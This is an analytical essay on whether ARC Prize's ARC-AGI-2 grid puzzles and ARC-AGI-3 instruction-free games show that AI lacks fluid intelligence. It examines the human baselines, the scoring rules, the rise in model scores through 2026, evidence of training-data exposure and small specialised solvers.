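# The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 reveal missing fluid intelligence

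## The foundation and its argument

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit organisation that builds tests of artificial intelligence. It looks for tasks that untrained people can solve but the best AI systems cannot when the test is released. It is named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The foundation argues that the gap between human and machine scores shows that AI lacks fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by working out new rules rather than applying existing knowledge. Its recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), a set of harder puzzles in the original format, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), a set of small video games without instructions. The "AGI" in the tests' names stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind.

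Both benchmarks exposed a large gap at launch, when leading models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Both gaps had largely closed by December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25% in the foundation's own ARC-AGI-2 competition. It also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only 70.3% with the software the foundation uses to compare companies. Because scores rose so quickly, a lack of fluid intelligence may not have been what held the earlier models back.

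### From competition to foundation

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize in June 2024 as a $1 million competition. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* quotes their slogan, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed". More than 1,400 teams entered, and none reached the 85% needed to win the grand prize.

In January 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced that it was becoming a non-profit foundation, with Greg Kamradt, who had co-led the 2024 competition, as president. Chollet and Knoop had paid for everything until then. The foundation's stated mission is to identify, measure and ultimately close the gap between people and AI on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Most other makers of AI benchmarks were writing ever harder expert exams.

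The foundation's technical paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets two conditions for AGI. The system must be able to learn every skill that people can learn, and it must need no more resources than they do to learn it. Under the second condition, a machine that matched human experts at everything would not qualify if it needed a million practice runs where a person needs ten. A popular alternative defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects this as a measure of intelligence because it considers only what a system can already do.

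### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

That objection goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and chess illustrates it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we can fairly infer that the person is intelligent. We can't infer the same of a program, because its engineers can write the strategy in by hand or supply as many practice games as it needs. Chollet says they can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or training data, so we can learn little from the program's score about how well it would handle a different game.

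Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge of cards reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after five hands and the other after five thousand. By this definition, the first is more intelligent. The comparison would not show this if the first player had spent years on a nearly identical game. Chollet's formal version puts prior knowledge and experience on a single scale and accounts for how much the new task differs from anything the system has met. A fair comparison then needs a shared range of tasks, a fixed level of skill that both parties can reach, and similar prior knowledge.

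The last condition is hard to meet because nobody can measure all of a person's knowledge, let alone a language model's. Chollet therefore built tests that draw only on core knowledge, the basic notions people are thought to have from early childhood, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goal-directed agents. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things.

Each puzzle in the 2019 set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids up to 30 cells on a side. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids (3.3 on average), works out the hidden rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new input. Here is an invented example, with G for green, R for red, B for blue and a dot for black:

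```
Example 1                         Example 2
input           output            input           output
G G G G . .     G G G G . .       . R . . . .     . . . . . .
G R . G . R     G B . G . .       . . . . . R     . . . . . .
G . R G . .     G . B G . .       . . G G G G     . . G G G G
G G G G . .     G G G G . .       R . G . R G     . . G . B G
. . . . . .     . . . . . .       . . G . . G     . . G . . G
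. R . . . .     . . . . . .       . . G G G G     . . G G G G
```

In the first example, two red cells turn blue and two vanish. Several rules would fit. Red cells might turn blue if they are near the top left, if they touch green, or if they are inside the green frame. The second example rules out the first two, because a red cell near the top left vanishes, and so does one that sits directly on top of the frame, touching green. The test input might then be a larger grid with two frames, one of them L-shaped, and the solver must draw the whole output with every cell correct.

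"Learning" here means learning within a single puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. A solver could excel at this and still be unable to learn a trade over several months.

### The o3 result

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported much higher scores for o3-preview, which OpenAI had let the organisers test. This was an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). On 100 tasks that OpenAI had not seen, it scored 75.7% with six attempts sampled per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power. At prices the organisers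 later revised, the first run cost about $26 a task and the second $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a task they had paid people.

ARC Prize took this as the first real sign of adaptation to novelty in such a model. It argued that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text, and that a prompt retrieves the one that fits best. If none fits, the model cannot solve the problem. o3 appeared to search through many possible chains of reasoning and so assemble a new program for each puzzle. This description of o3 was guesswork, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked. The jump in score is better evidence, since four years of larger models had added only five points and a change of method added about seventy.

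There are two reasons to discount the number somewhat. First, OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the organisers had no version without that training to compare it with. Second, older programs that tried huge numbers of combinations had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1, and nobody regards that method as fluid intelligence. Whether a high score shows fluid intelligence therefore depends on how the system reached it.

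Four months later, OpenAI released a different o3 with less computing power and no direct training on the puzzles, which allowed a partial check. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The model likely had some indirect exposure to the puzzles, since they are public, but GPT-4o presumably did too and scored only a tenth as high. Practice on the puzzles therefore probably doesn't explain most of the jump. The same o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which gave the foundation a new gap to point to.

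### From a low score to a missing ability

The inference that the foundation draws from such gaps has four steps:

1. People with no special training solve the tasks.
2. The tasks require only core knowledge.
3. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, fail the tasks despite holding far more knowledge than any person.
4. So the models' trouble is not a shortage of knowledge. It lies in adapting to novelty, which is to say in fluid intelligence.

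This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if nothing else could have caused the failure. Step 2 leaves one gap, because a language model may lack core knowledge in usable form even if the task requires nothing more. A child learns what "inside" means by putting things in boxes, whereas a language model typically receives the grid as rows of digits. Chollet expected the builders of a solver to have to encode these notions by hand, and considered doing so a critical problem for AI in its own right. A model might therefore fail because it handles shapes poorly, while still adapting well to novelty expressed in words.

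It is also unclear how much a few hundred puzzles can tell us about intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the benchmark measures aptitude at one class of puzzle. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and called his claims for the test "highly speculative". In support, he noted that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict their success across other mental tasks. But he rejects the same inference for chess, because a link that holds among humans need not hold for a machine that reaches its score by another route. This objection makes a high ARC score weak evidence of general intelligence and a low score weak evidence of a general deficit.

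### A missing ingredient or a moving gap

Step 4 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, current systems lack an ingredient that scaling (more data, larger models, more computing power) will not supply. This is a prediction, and it can turn out wrong. On the weak reading, the tasks only mark what the foundation calls the residual gap, meaning whatever people can still learn easily and AI cannot at a given time. That gap is supposed to move as AI improves. This reading is much less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists or what would close it.

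The foundation has asserted both the strong and weak versions of its claim, sometimes on the same page. Its 2024 slogan about stalled progress was the strong version, aimed at ordinary language models. The o3 result arguably supported it, since reasoning models were a new idea and not just a bigger GPT-4, and ARC Prize drew that conclusion at the time. But its post on o3 also contains the classic statement of the weak version, that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

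With ARC-AGI-2, the foundation applied the strong version of its argument to reasoning models. Its launch announcement said that some missing capabilities "do not spontaneously emerge" from scaling up (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* went further. Under the heading "Scale is Not Enough", it argued that log-linear scaling, in which multiplying resources by the same factor raises the score by a similar amount each time, would be insufficient to beat the benchmark, and that progress would require new algorithms or novel systems. This is the foundation's published claim on the subject most open to contradiction by later evidence, but it is hard to test cleanly because AI companies rarely disclose how much of an improvement came from scale and how much from new methods.

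The foundation had softened its position by December 2025. ARC Prize (2025), its review of the year's results, credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and judged that high accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, though efficiency still required new ideas. It kept a narrower version of the strong claim, that these models reason well only in areas where they already have knowledge, a limit people do not share. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats this claim in April 2026 and, a few pages later, describes the remaining gap as "definitionally a moving target".

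The foundation mostly argues the weak version in its response to the high ARC-AGI-3 scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the model a step change but denied that it was AGI. The post also acknowledged that the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even in games it could solve, whereas Astra generally needed fewer. ARC Prize now locates the remaining gap in open-ended innovation and discovery, and according to Faisal it plans an ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test for an "invention gap". Testing for invention fits poorly with a series built on tasks that are easy for humans, since few ordinary people can invent something on request.

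A moving gap is a reasonable thing to measure, but it cannot rescue a wrong diagnosis of an earlier one. Three rival explanations hold that the launch scores never showed a lack of fluid intelligence in the first place:

- The human baseline flatters people, because a task can count as solvable by humans when only some of those who tried it succeeded.
- Training on similar tasks explains success and failure alike: models do badly on an unfamiliar format and well once they have practised on enough lookalikes.
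- The test setup handicaps models, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues, by making them discard their earlier reasoning as they play.

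## ARC-AGI-2: the low scores of 2025 and how they were overcome

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because o3 had done so well on the first set of puzzles and partly because that set had faults. In the first public competition, in 2020, most successful entries used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations. The best entry solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but ARC Prize later found that the entries together had solved 49%. The organisers then reused the same 100 hidden puzzles until 2024 and gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could tune their programs to puzzles they had never seen by watching which changes raised the score.

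### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids and the few worked examples, and a solver gets two attempts at each test grid. The test sets exclude every puzzle that an entrant solved in 2020. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas. There are 1,000 public training puzzles and three test sets of 120: a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and for the prize competition's running leaderboard, and a fully private set for the competition's final ranking.

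The designers also studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new puzzles around those failures. One failure involved symbols. Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from the public set, in the same notation as before, with X for grey:

```
input                        output
R R R . B B B B B . .        R R R . B B B B B . .
R . R . B . B . B . .        R . R . B . B . B . .
R R R . B B B B B . .        R R R . B B B B B . .
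. . . . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . . . .
X X X . . . X X X X .        B B B . . . R R R R .
X . X . . . X . . X .        B . B . . . R . . R .
X X X X X . X X X X .        B B B B B . R R R R .
. . X . X . . . . X .        . . B . B . . . . R .
. . X X X . . . . . .        . . B B B . . . . . .
```

The rectangles at the top are a key. The red one has one hole and the blue one has two, so the grey shape with one hole turns red and the one with two turns blue. The shape on the right encloses two black cells, but they touch, so they make a single hole. A solver that counted cells would wrongly colour it blue. The next grid might use a different key, so it doesn't help to memorise that one hole means red. In its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) reported that models given this kind of puzzle checked for symmetry and identified connected parts, but didn't assign meaning to the symbols.

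Models also had trouble combining rules that interact. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. Another difficulty was applying a rule according to context, for example when shapes go left or right depending on the colour of their outlines.

These diagnoses are plausible, but the launch post illustrates each with a single puzzle and gives no failure rates. Also, if you write puzzles around the failures of current models, those models will probably score badly. We can conclude from their scores that people and models differ somewhere, but we learn much less about how often they would differ on puzzles chosen without the models in mind.

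### Scores at launch

ARC Prize published these starting scores on 24 March 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled panel | 98% | 100% | $17 |
| People, average | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| ARChitects, 2024 competition winner | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
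| o3-mini, high setting | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

The differences among the systems' scores mean very little. On a set of 120 puzzles, 3% is three or four puzzles, and ARC Prize treats anything below 5% as noise. By mid-May its figure for o3-mini had risen from zero to 3.0%, the same as the full o3. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 1.6%, ahead of o1-pro at 0.9%. Every system did badly, and the scores were too low to tell whether reasoning models were better at these puzzles than a five-year-old search program.

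In the launch post, ARC Prize also estimated that o3 might reach 15 to 20% with very high computing power, at thousands of dollars per task. Its slogan for the benchmark, "Scale is Not Enough", therefore allowed for extra computing to raise scores, though at an absurd price.

### What the human scores measure

To check that ordinary people could solve the puzzles, the foundation tested just over 400 members of the public, mostly in a conference room in San Diego. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants were paid $115 to $150 for attending plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to ARC Prize, nine or ten people on average tried each puzzle, and a puzzle stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

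The 100% in the launch table follows from that rule, because the foundation discarded every puzzle with fewer than two solvers. The figure doesn't mean that any one person solved all the remaining puzzles. The filter is also fairly lenient. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve, there is about a 23% chance that at least two will solve it. Some of the puzzles that got through must be ones that most people fail.

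A single AI system should therefore be compared with the average person, who scored about 60%. The foundation has published other averages too, and they differ mainly because they cover different puzzles:

- The 60% appears to refer to the semi-private set, the one on which the foundation scores commercial models.
- Participants solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted (8,277 of 13,405), including grids from puzzles that the foundation later dropped.
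- After selection, the share of attempted grids that people solved was 66%. If one works out a success rate by puzzle instead, the figure is 75%.

The last two figures probably include the public training set, where the foundation put the puzzles that most people found easy. That would explain why they are higher than 60%. The published solving times are also consistent with each other. The median was 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones. The mean for a completed task was 2.7 minutes, presumably because a few slow solvers raised it.

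The 60% may well be too low as a measure of human ability. The foundation counted any puzzle that a participant looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping the hard puzzles. People with more time and more motivation might do much better.

The gap at launch was still large, since 60% is far above 4%. The choice of baseline matters more for deciding when the gap closed.

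### Cost per task

The foundation reports cost alongside scores because a program with unlimited time could solve the puzzles by exhaustive search, which the foundation does not regard as intelligence. Readers couldn't distinguish the two from the score alone. It measures cost in money because money is the easiest resource to compare between people and machines.

The $17 cost for people is mostly an attendance fee. An average session produced about 16 solved grids, so the fee came to $7 to $9 per solved grid, before the $5 reward. The foundation had set the fee with no-shows in mind, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. It thinks the true cost of human solving is nearer $2 to $5 a task. On that estimate, people were far cheaper than o3-preview in March 2025, though not cheaper than the small systems that solved almost nothing.

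The comparison is a much weaker guide to intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the price of running a finished model leaves out all the experience that went into it. A system that had practised on a million similar puzzles could solve new ones for pennies. Its cost per task would make it look very efficient, but by Chollet's definition it would be very inefficient.

### How the scores rose

Scores began to climb in earnest in late 2025:

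| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | private | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | semi-private | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | semi-private | $77.16 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | semi-private | $30.57 |
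| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | semi-private | $1.90 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.08% | semi-private | $2.74 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | semi-private | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | semi-private | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | private | – |

The foundation's forecast for o3 lasted about eight months. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the predicted score for around a thousandth of the predicted price.

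Poetiq, a small AI company, got its result from a refinement loop, which ARC Prize (2025) called the central theme of the year. Software asks a model for a solution, checks it against the worked examples, tells the model what went wrong and asks again. This suits the puzzles because a correct rule must reproduce every example, so the software can catch many wrong guesses before submitting an answer. Poetiq beat Deep Think, Google's slower and more expensive reasoning mode, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) took this as a sign that progress was moving away from simply making models bigger.

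In late December, Poetiq ran the same kind of loop on GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public set for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). AI therefore passed the average person's score on the public puzzles about nine months after launch, but even GPT-6.2's 95.8%, listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, is slightly below the pooled panel's 100%.

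Whether the foundation was right that scale would not be enough depends on the kind of scale. Spending more on each puzzle was a poor way to make progress. Deep Think cost about 95 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 14 percentage points higher. At roughly $2 per puzzle, scores rose from 37.6% for Opus 4.5 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2, and then to 71.67% for Opus 4.8 on its medium setting, a figure from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the improvement came from better models, but the companies don't disclose what made them better, so the foundation's claim that new ideas were needed remains unsettled.

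The competition results are harder to attribute to leaked puzzles. The semi-private puzzles might have leaked through company interfaces, but competition entries run offline on limited hardware, and AI companies never see the fully private puzzles. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the fully private set in December 2026. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already announced that the 2026 contest would be the last to use these puzzles.

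### Practice on similar puzzles

A system can benefit from practice without seeing the test, and the foundation's own explanation for the rise in scores relies on this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe testing Gemini 3 Deep Think with software that sends each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta, which matches the ARC colour code. Its training data must have included ARC material.

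They conclude that a hidden test set no longer gives full protection. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model that has trained on many public ones can become good at the whole family without seeing any test items. ARC-AGI-2 may be especially exposed to this, because the foundation matched the difficulty of its public and private test sets so that scores would be comparable. The foundation did remove puzzles that could be solved by the same program, so a model can't just reuse an old answer, but it can still learn the parts that the designers draw on, such as keys, frames and holes.

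The colour code is good evidence that models were exposed to the puzzles but poor evidence of how much this helped them, since a model could pick up the code from any web page that discusses the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't say how much the exposure helped, or whether the companies intended it. NVARC is better evidence that practice raises scores. Its team started from the ARChitects' system, which had scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and reached 24.03% with heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. The team also made other changes, so we can't credit the whole gain to practice on those puzzles, but such practice was plainly a large part of the plan.

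There is also good evidence that the models were doing some reasoning. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without retraining the model, so the gain came from what the system did while working on the puzzles. Access to the public puzzles isn't enough to explain high scores, since every developer has it and scores still vary widely. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which the foundation listed in October 2026, scored 1.9%.

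These two accounts are compatible, since training could supply the parts and reasoning could put them together. Chollet and colleagues more or less accept this. They also claim that knowledge limits AI reasoning but not human reasoning, and they cite the models' gold-medal results in mathematics and success in competitive programming, both areas with abundant training material.

This claim is hard to disprove because nobody has an independent measure of how well a model's training covers an area, so good or bad coverage can explain any result. Chollet and colleagues also cite no experiment to support the contrast with people. The adults tested in San Diego had spent years reading maps and charts and already knew what a key was. Keys are not on the usual list of core knowledge. If a model needs to have seen keys before it can solve the hole-counting puzzle, it may differ less from those adults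 than the foundation suggests.

The scores can't settle whether models have fluid intelligence, because the foundation grades only the final grid, and a system can get that right through a rule the designer never intended. A better test would give models equally hard puzzles in an unpublished format, which is roughly what the foundation attempted when it moved to games.

### Small and specialised solvers

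Some of the systems that do well on these puzzles can do almost nothing else. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network with 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, searching for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, repeatedly revises a draft answer and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

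In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes another small network that scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after being trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which helps anyone building a specialist model.

AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It scores 13.33% on the public set for $0.000035 a task, and 31.53% on the competition leaderboard when combined with NVARC. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show fluid intelligence. This is defensible by Chollet's standard, since AlexNot's built-in knowledge is close to what the test assumes people have, and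 it needs very little computing. The obvious objection is that they chose the detectors knowing what ARC puzzles look like.

CompressARC makes low scores harder to interpret. Despite having no knowledge of the world, it beat GPT-4.5's 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of puzzles. The foundation can reply that its test should favour a system that adapts a little without such knowledge over one that has vast knowledge but adapts badly. But CompressARC adapts only to coloured grids, so its result fits equally well with the idea that GPT-4.5 handled grids badly, whatever it could do with new problems in words.

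High scores have a similar problem. Fields Model, running offline on competition hardware, came within five points of GPT-6.2, one of the most capable general models. We therefore can't tell from a score above 90% whether a system reasons well in general or has become very good at working out new rules within one familiar kind of puzzle.

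## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games and the human baseline

In a grid puzzle, the solver gets all the evidence at the start, in worked examples from which it must infer the rule. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that the real world rarely supplies information so conveniently, and that an intelligent system has to seek it out. The foundation therefore moved to games without instructions, in which the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

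The foundation says the games test four abilities:

- **Exploration:** getting information by trying things out.
- **Modelling:** turning those observations into a general picture of how the game works, good enough to predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** deciding what to aim for when nobody has stated the goal.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a sequence of moves and changing it when something unexpected happens.

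Grid puzzles already tested modelling, but the other three abilities are largely new. ARC Prize's earlier *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) also listed memory, meaning what a player chooses to store for later. The final list omits it, though a player with a poor memory will do badly at all four.

The foundation also wanted to make practice on similar tasks less useful than it had been for ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, and the private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. New games had to differ from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

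### What a player sees and does

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players can press five keys, undo a move or click on any cell, though most games use only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Like the puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so the designers avoid even conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

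One of the first public games was ls20, in which the player steers a tile through a maze. Here is an invented map, much smaller than the real one, that works like the first level:

```
W W W W W W W W W
W W W W D W W W W      D  door
W . . . . . . . W      S  switch
W . W W W W . . W      P  the player's tile
W . . S . W . . W      W  wall
W . . . . . . P W
W W W W W W W W W
```

The door displays a target symbol. An icon shows the symbol the player is carrying, and a bar shows how many moves remain. Stepping on the switch changes the carried symbol, and once the two symbols match, the player can go through the door. Someone who knew all this would need 13 moves, five to reach the switch and eight to reach the door.

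A first-time player has to discover this rule and can go wrong in several ways. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, notes that the switch changes an icon far away on the screen. An agent that receives only the cells that changed can miss the connection and conclude that the switch does nothing. In *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, researchers from the AI company Tufa Labs describe agents that worked out the rule and matched the symbols, but stopped at the cell below the door because they took the door for a place outside the maze. The researchers said a person would just try one more step.

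Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) report in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the second level adds pick-ups that refill the supply of moves, and the third adds colour to the symbol. By the eighth level of the preview version, the player could see only part of the map. Planning also gets harder. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tried to write a solver by hand and found that it had to check whether it could reach a place and still have enough moves to go somewhere else afterwards. Even so, about 80% of the code dealt with detecting objects, and the planning was comparatively simple.

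### The preview and brute force

ARC Prize tried out the format in July and August 2025 with three public games and a competition on three hidden ones. These were some of the results:

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | search guided by a small neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | search using a map of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
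| Explore It Till You Solve It | search using a map, without learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, learned which actions changed the image on the screen and favoured those. It had no concept of a maze or a goal. In the public game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

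The organisers ranked entries by levels completed, which made Fluxonian, an entry that used the language model GPT-4.1, look weak. It completed five hidden levels. Rudakov and colleagues, who built the third entry in the table, found that a player choosing actions at random completed six when limited to 4,000 actions per game. But Fluxonian had the second-highest score of any entry, because the score took account of how many actions each level required, and Fluxonian wasted far fewer moves than the search programs.

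The foundation concluded that some of its games were too easy to beat by brute force. Smit told Machine Learning Street Talk that it then made the benchmark harder for his method. In the new games, the timer bar moves even after a useless action, so a change in the picture no longer shows that an action had an effect. The foundation also ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that no level beyond the tutorial could be won by luck. Its stated limit was one random win per 10,000 tries at a level. Tutorials are evidently exempt, since random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

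### How the score works

The full benchmark makes efficiency the main measure. The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each game, the calculation is:

```
level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

game score  = sum of (level number × level score)
              -----------------------------------
                     sum of level numbers
```

An unfinished level scores zero, and the overall result is the average across games. Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baselines for the first three are 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent completes them in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then fails. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Each level is weighted by its number, and the five weights add up to 15, so the agent's game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%.

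This agent finished 60% of the levels. A simple average of its efficiency, with zeros for the two unfinished levels, would be 40%. Squaring each level's efficiency reduces the average to 30%, and giving later levels more weight reduces it to 15%. The foundation squares efficiency because it thinks an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person deserves much less than half the credit. It gives later levels more weight because a player can win a tutorial by luck but has to understand the game to win the final levels.

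The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because testing a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. This cut-off has little effect on the score for that level, since a model that finishes right at the limit earns only 4% of the credit. It has a larger effect on later levels, which a stopped model never reaches, so a model that learns slowly at first but would have played well afterwards gets no credit for that. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the cut-off may lower scores somewhat.

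Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. RHAE is therefore closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the dollar costs reported for ARC-AGI-2, but neither measure accounts for what the player learned beforehand.

### Do humans score 100%?

To set the baselines, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Sessions and pay were similar to those for ARC-AGI-2, and participants played each game only once. Ten people were meant to play each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The designers revised or dropped games that did not qualify.

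ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These numbers measure different things. The 100% follows from the selection rule, as with the pooled panel for ARC-AGI-2, while the 0.26% is GPT-5.4's RHAE score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the time that people and machines were not scored on the same scale.

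OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but the foundation's own data make this one plausible. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and players solved every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Unfinished games earn partial credit and finished games lose credit for extra moves, so the average score could be near 50%. People would probably score lower on the private games, which the foundation made harder.

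The foundation wanted to measure how efficiently people can learn a game, so it compared models with people who had learned it, not with the average visitor to its test centre. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions, which kept the standard high without letting a single exceptional run set it. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the upper median, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines as the middle player or, for an even number of players, whichever of the middle two took more actions. If four people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player's number of actions.

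ARC Prize gave luck as the main reason for the change. In at least one level, a wrong guess early on could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so a very tight baseline penalized bad luck. The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, which lets a player make up for a weak level with strong ones. A game score still can't exceed 100%.

The new baseline is less lenient than it sounds, because the median covers only the players who completed the level. When just two or three people finish a level, the upper median is still the second-best player. This happened on the final level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

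On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. I wouldn't go that far. The contrast is misleading, but the gap was real, because even if the right human figure is 48%, no leading model came close to it in March 2026.

### The launch scores

The foundation published scores for four models on the semi-private games at launch and revised them in April:

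| Model | March 2026 | April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The revision moved Opus from third place to first, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models. GPT-5.4's score fell, which an easier baseline alone can't explain.

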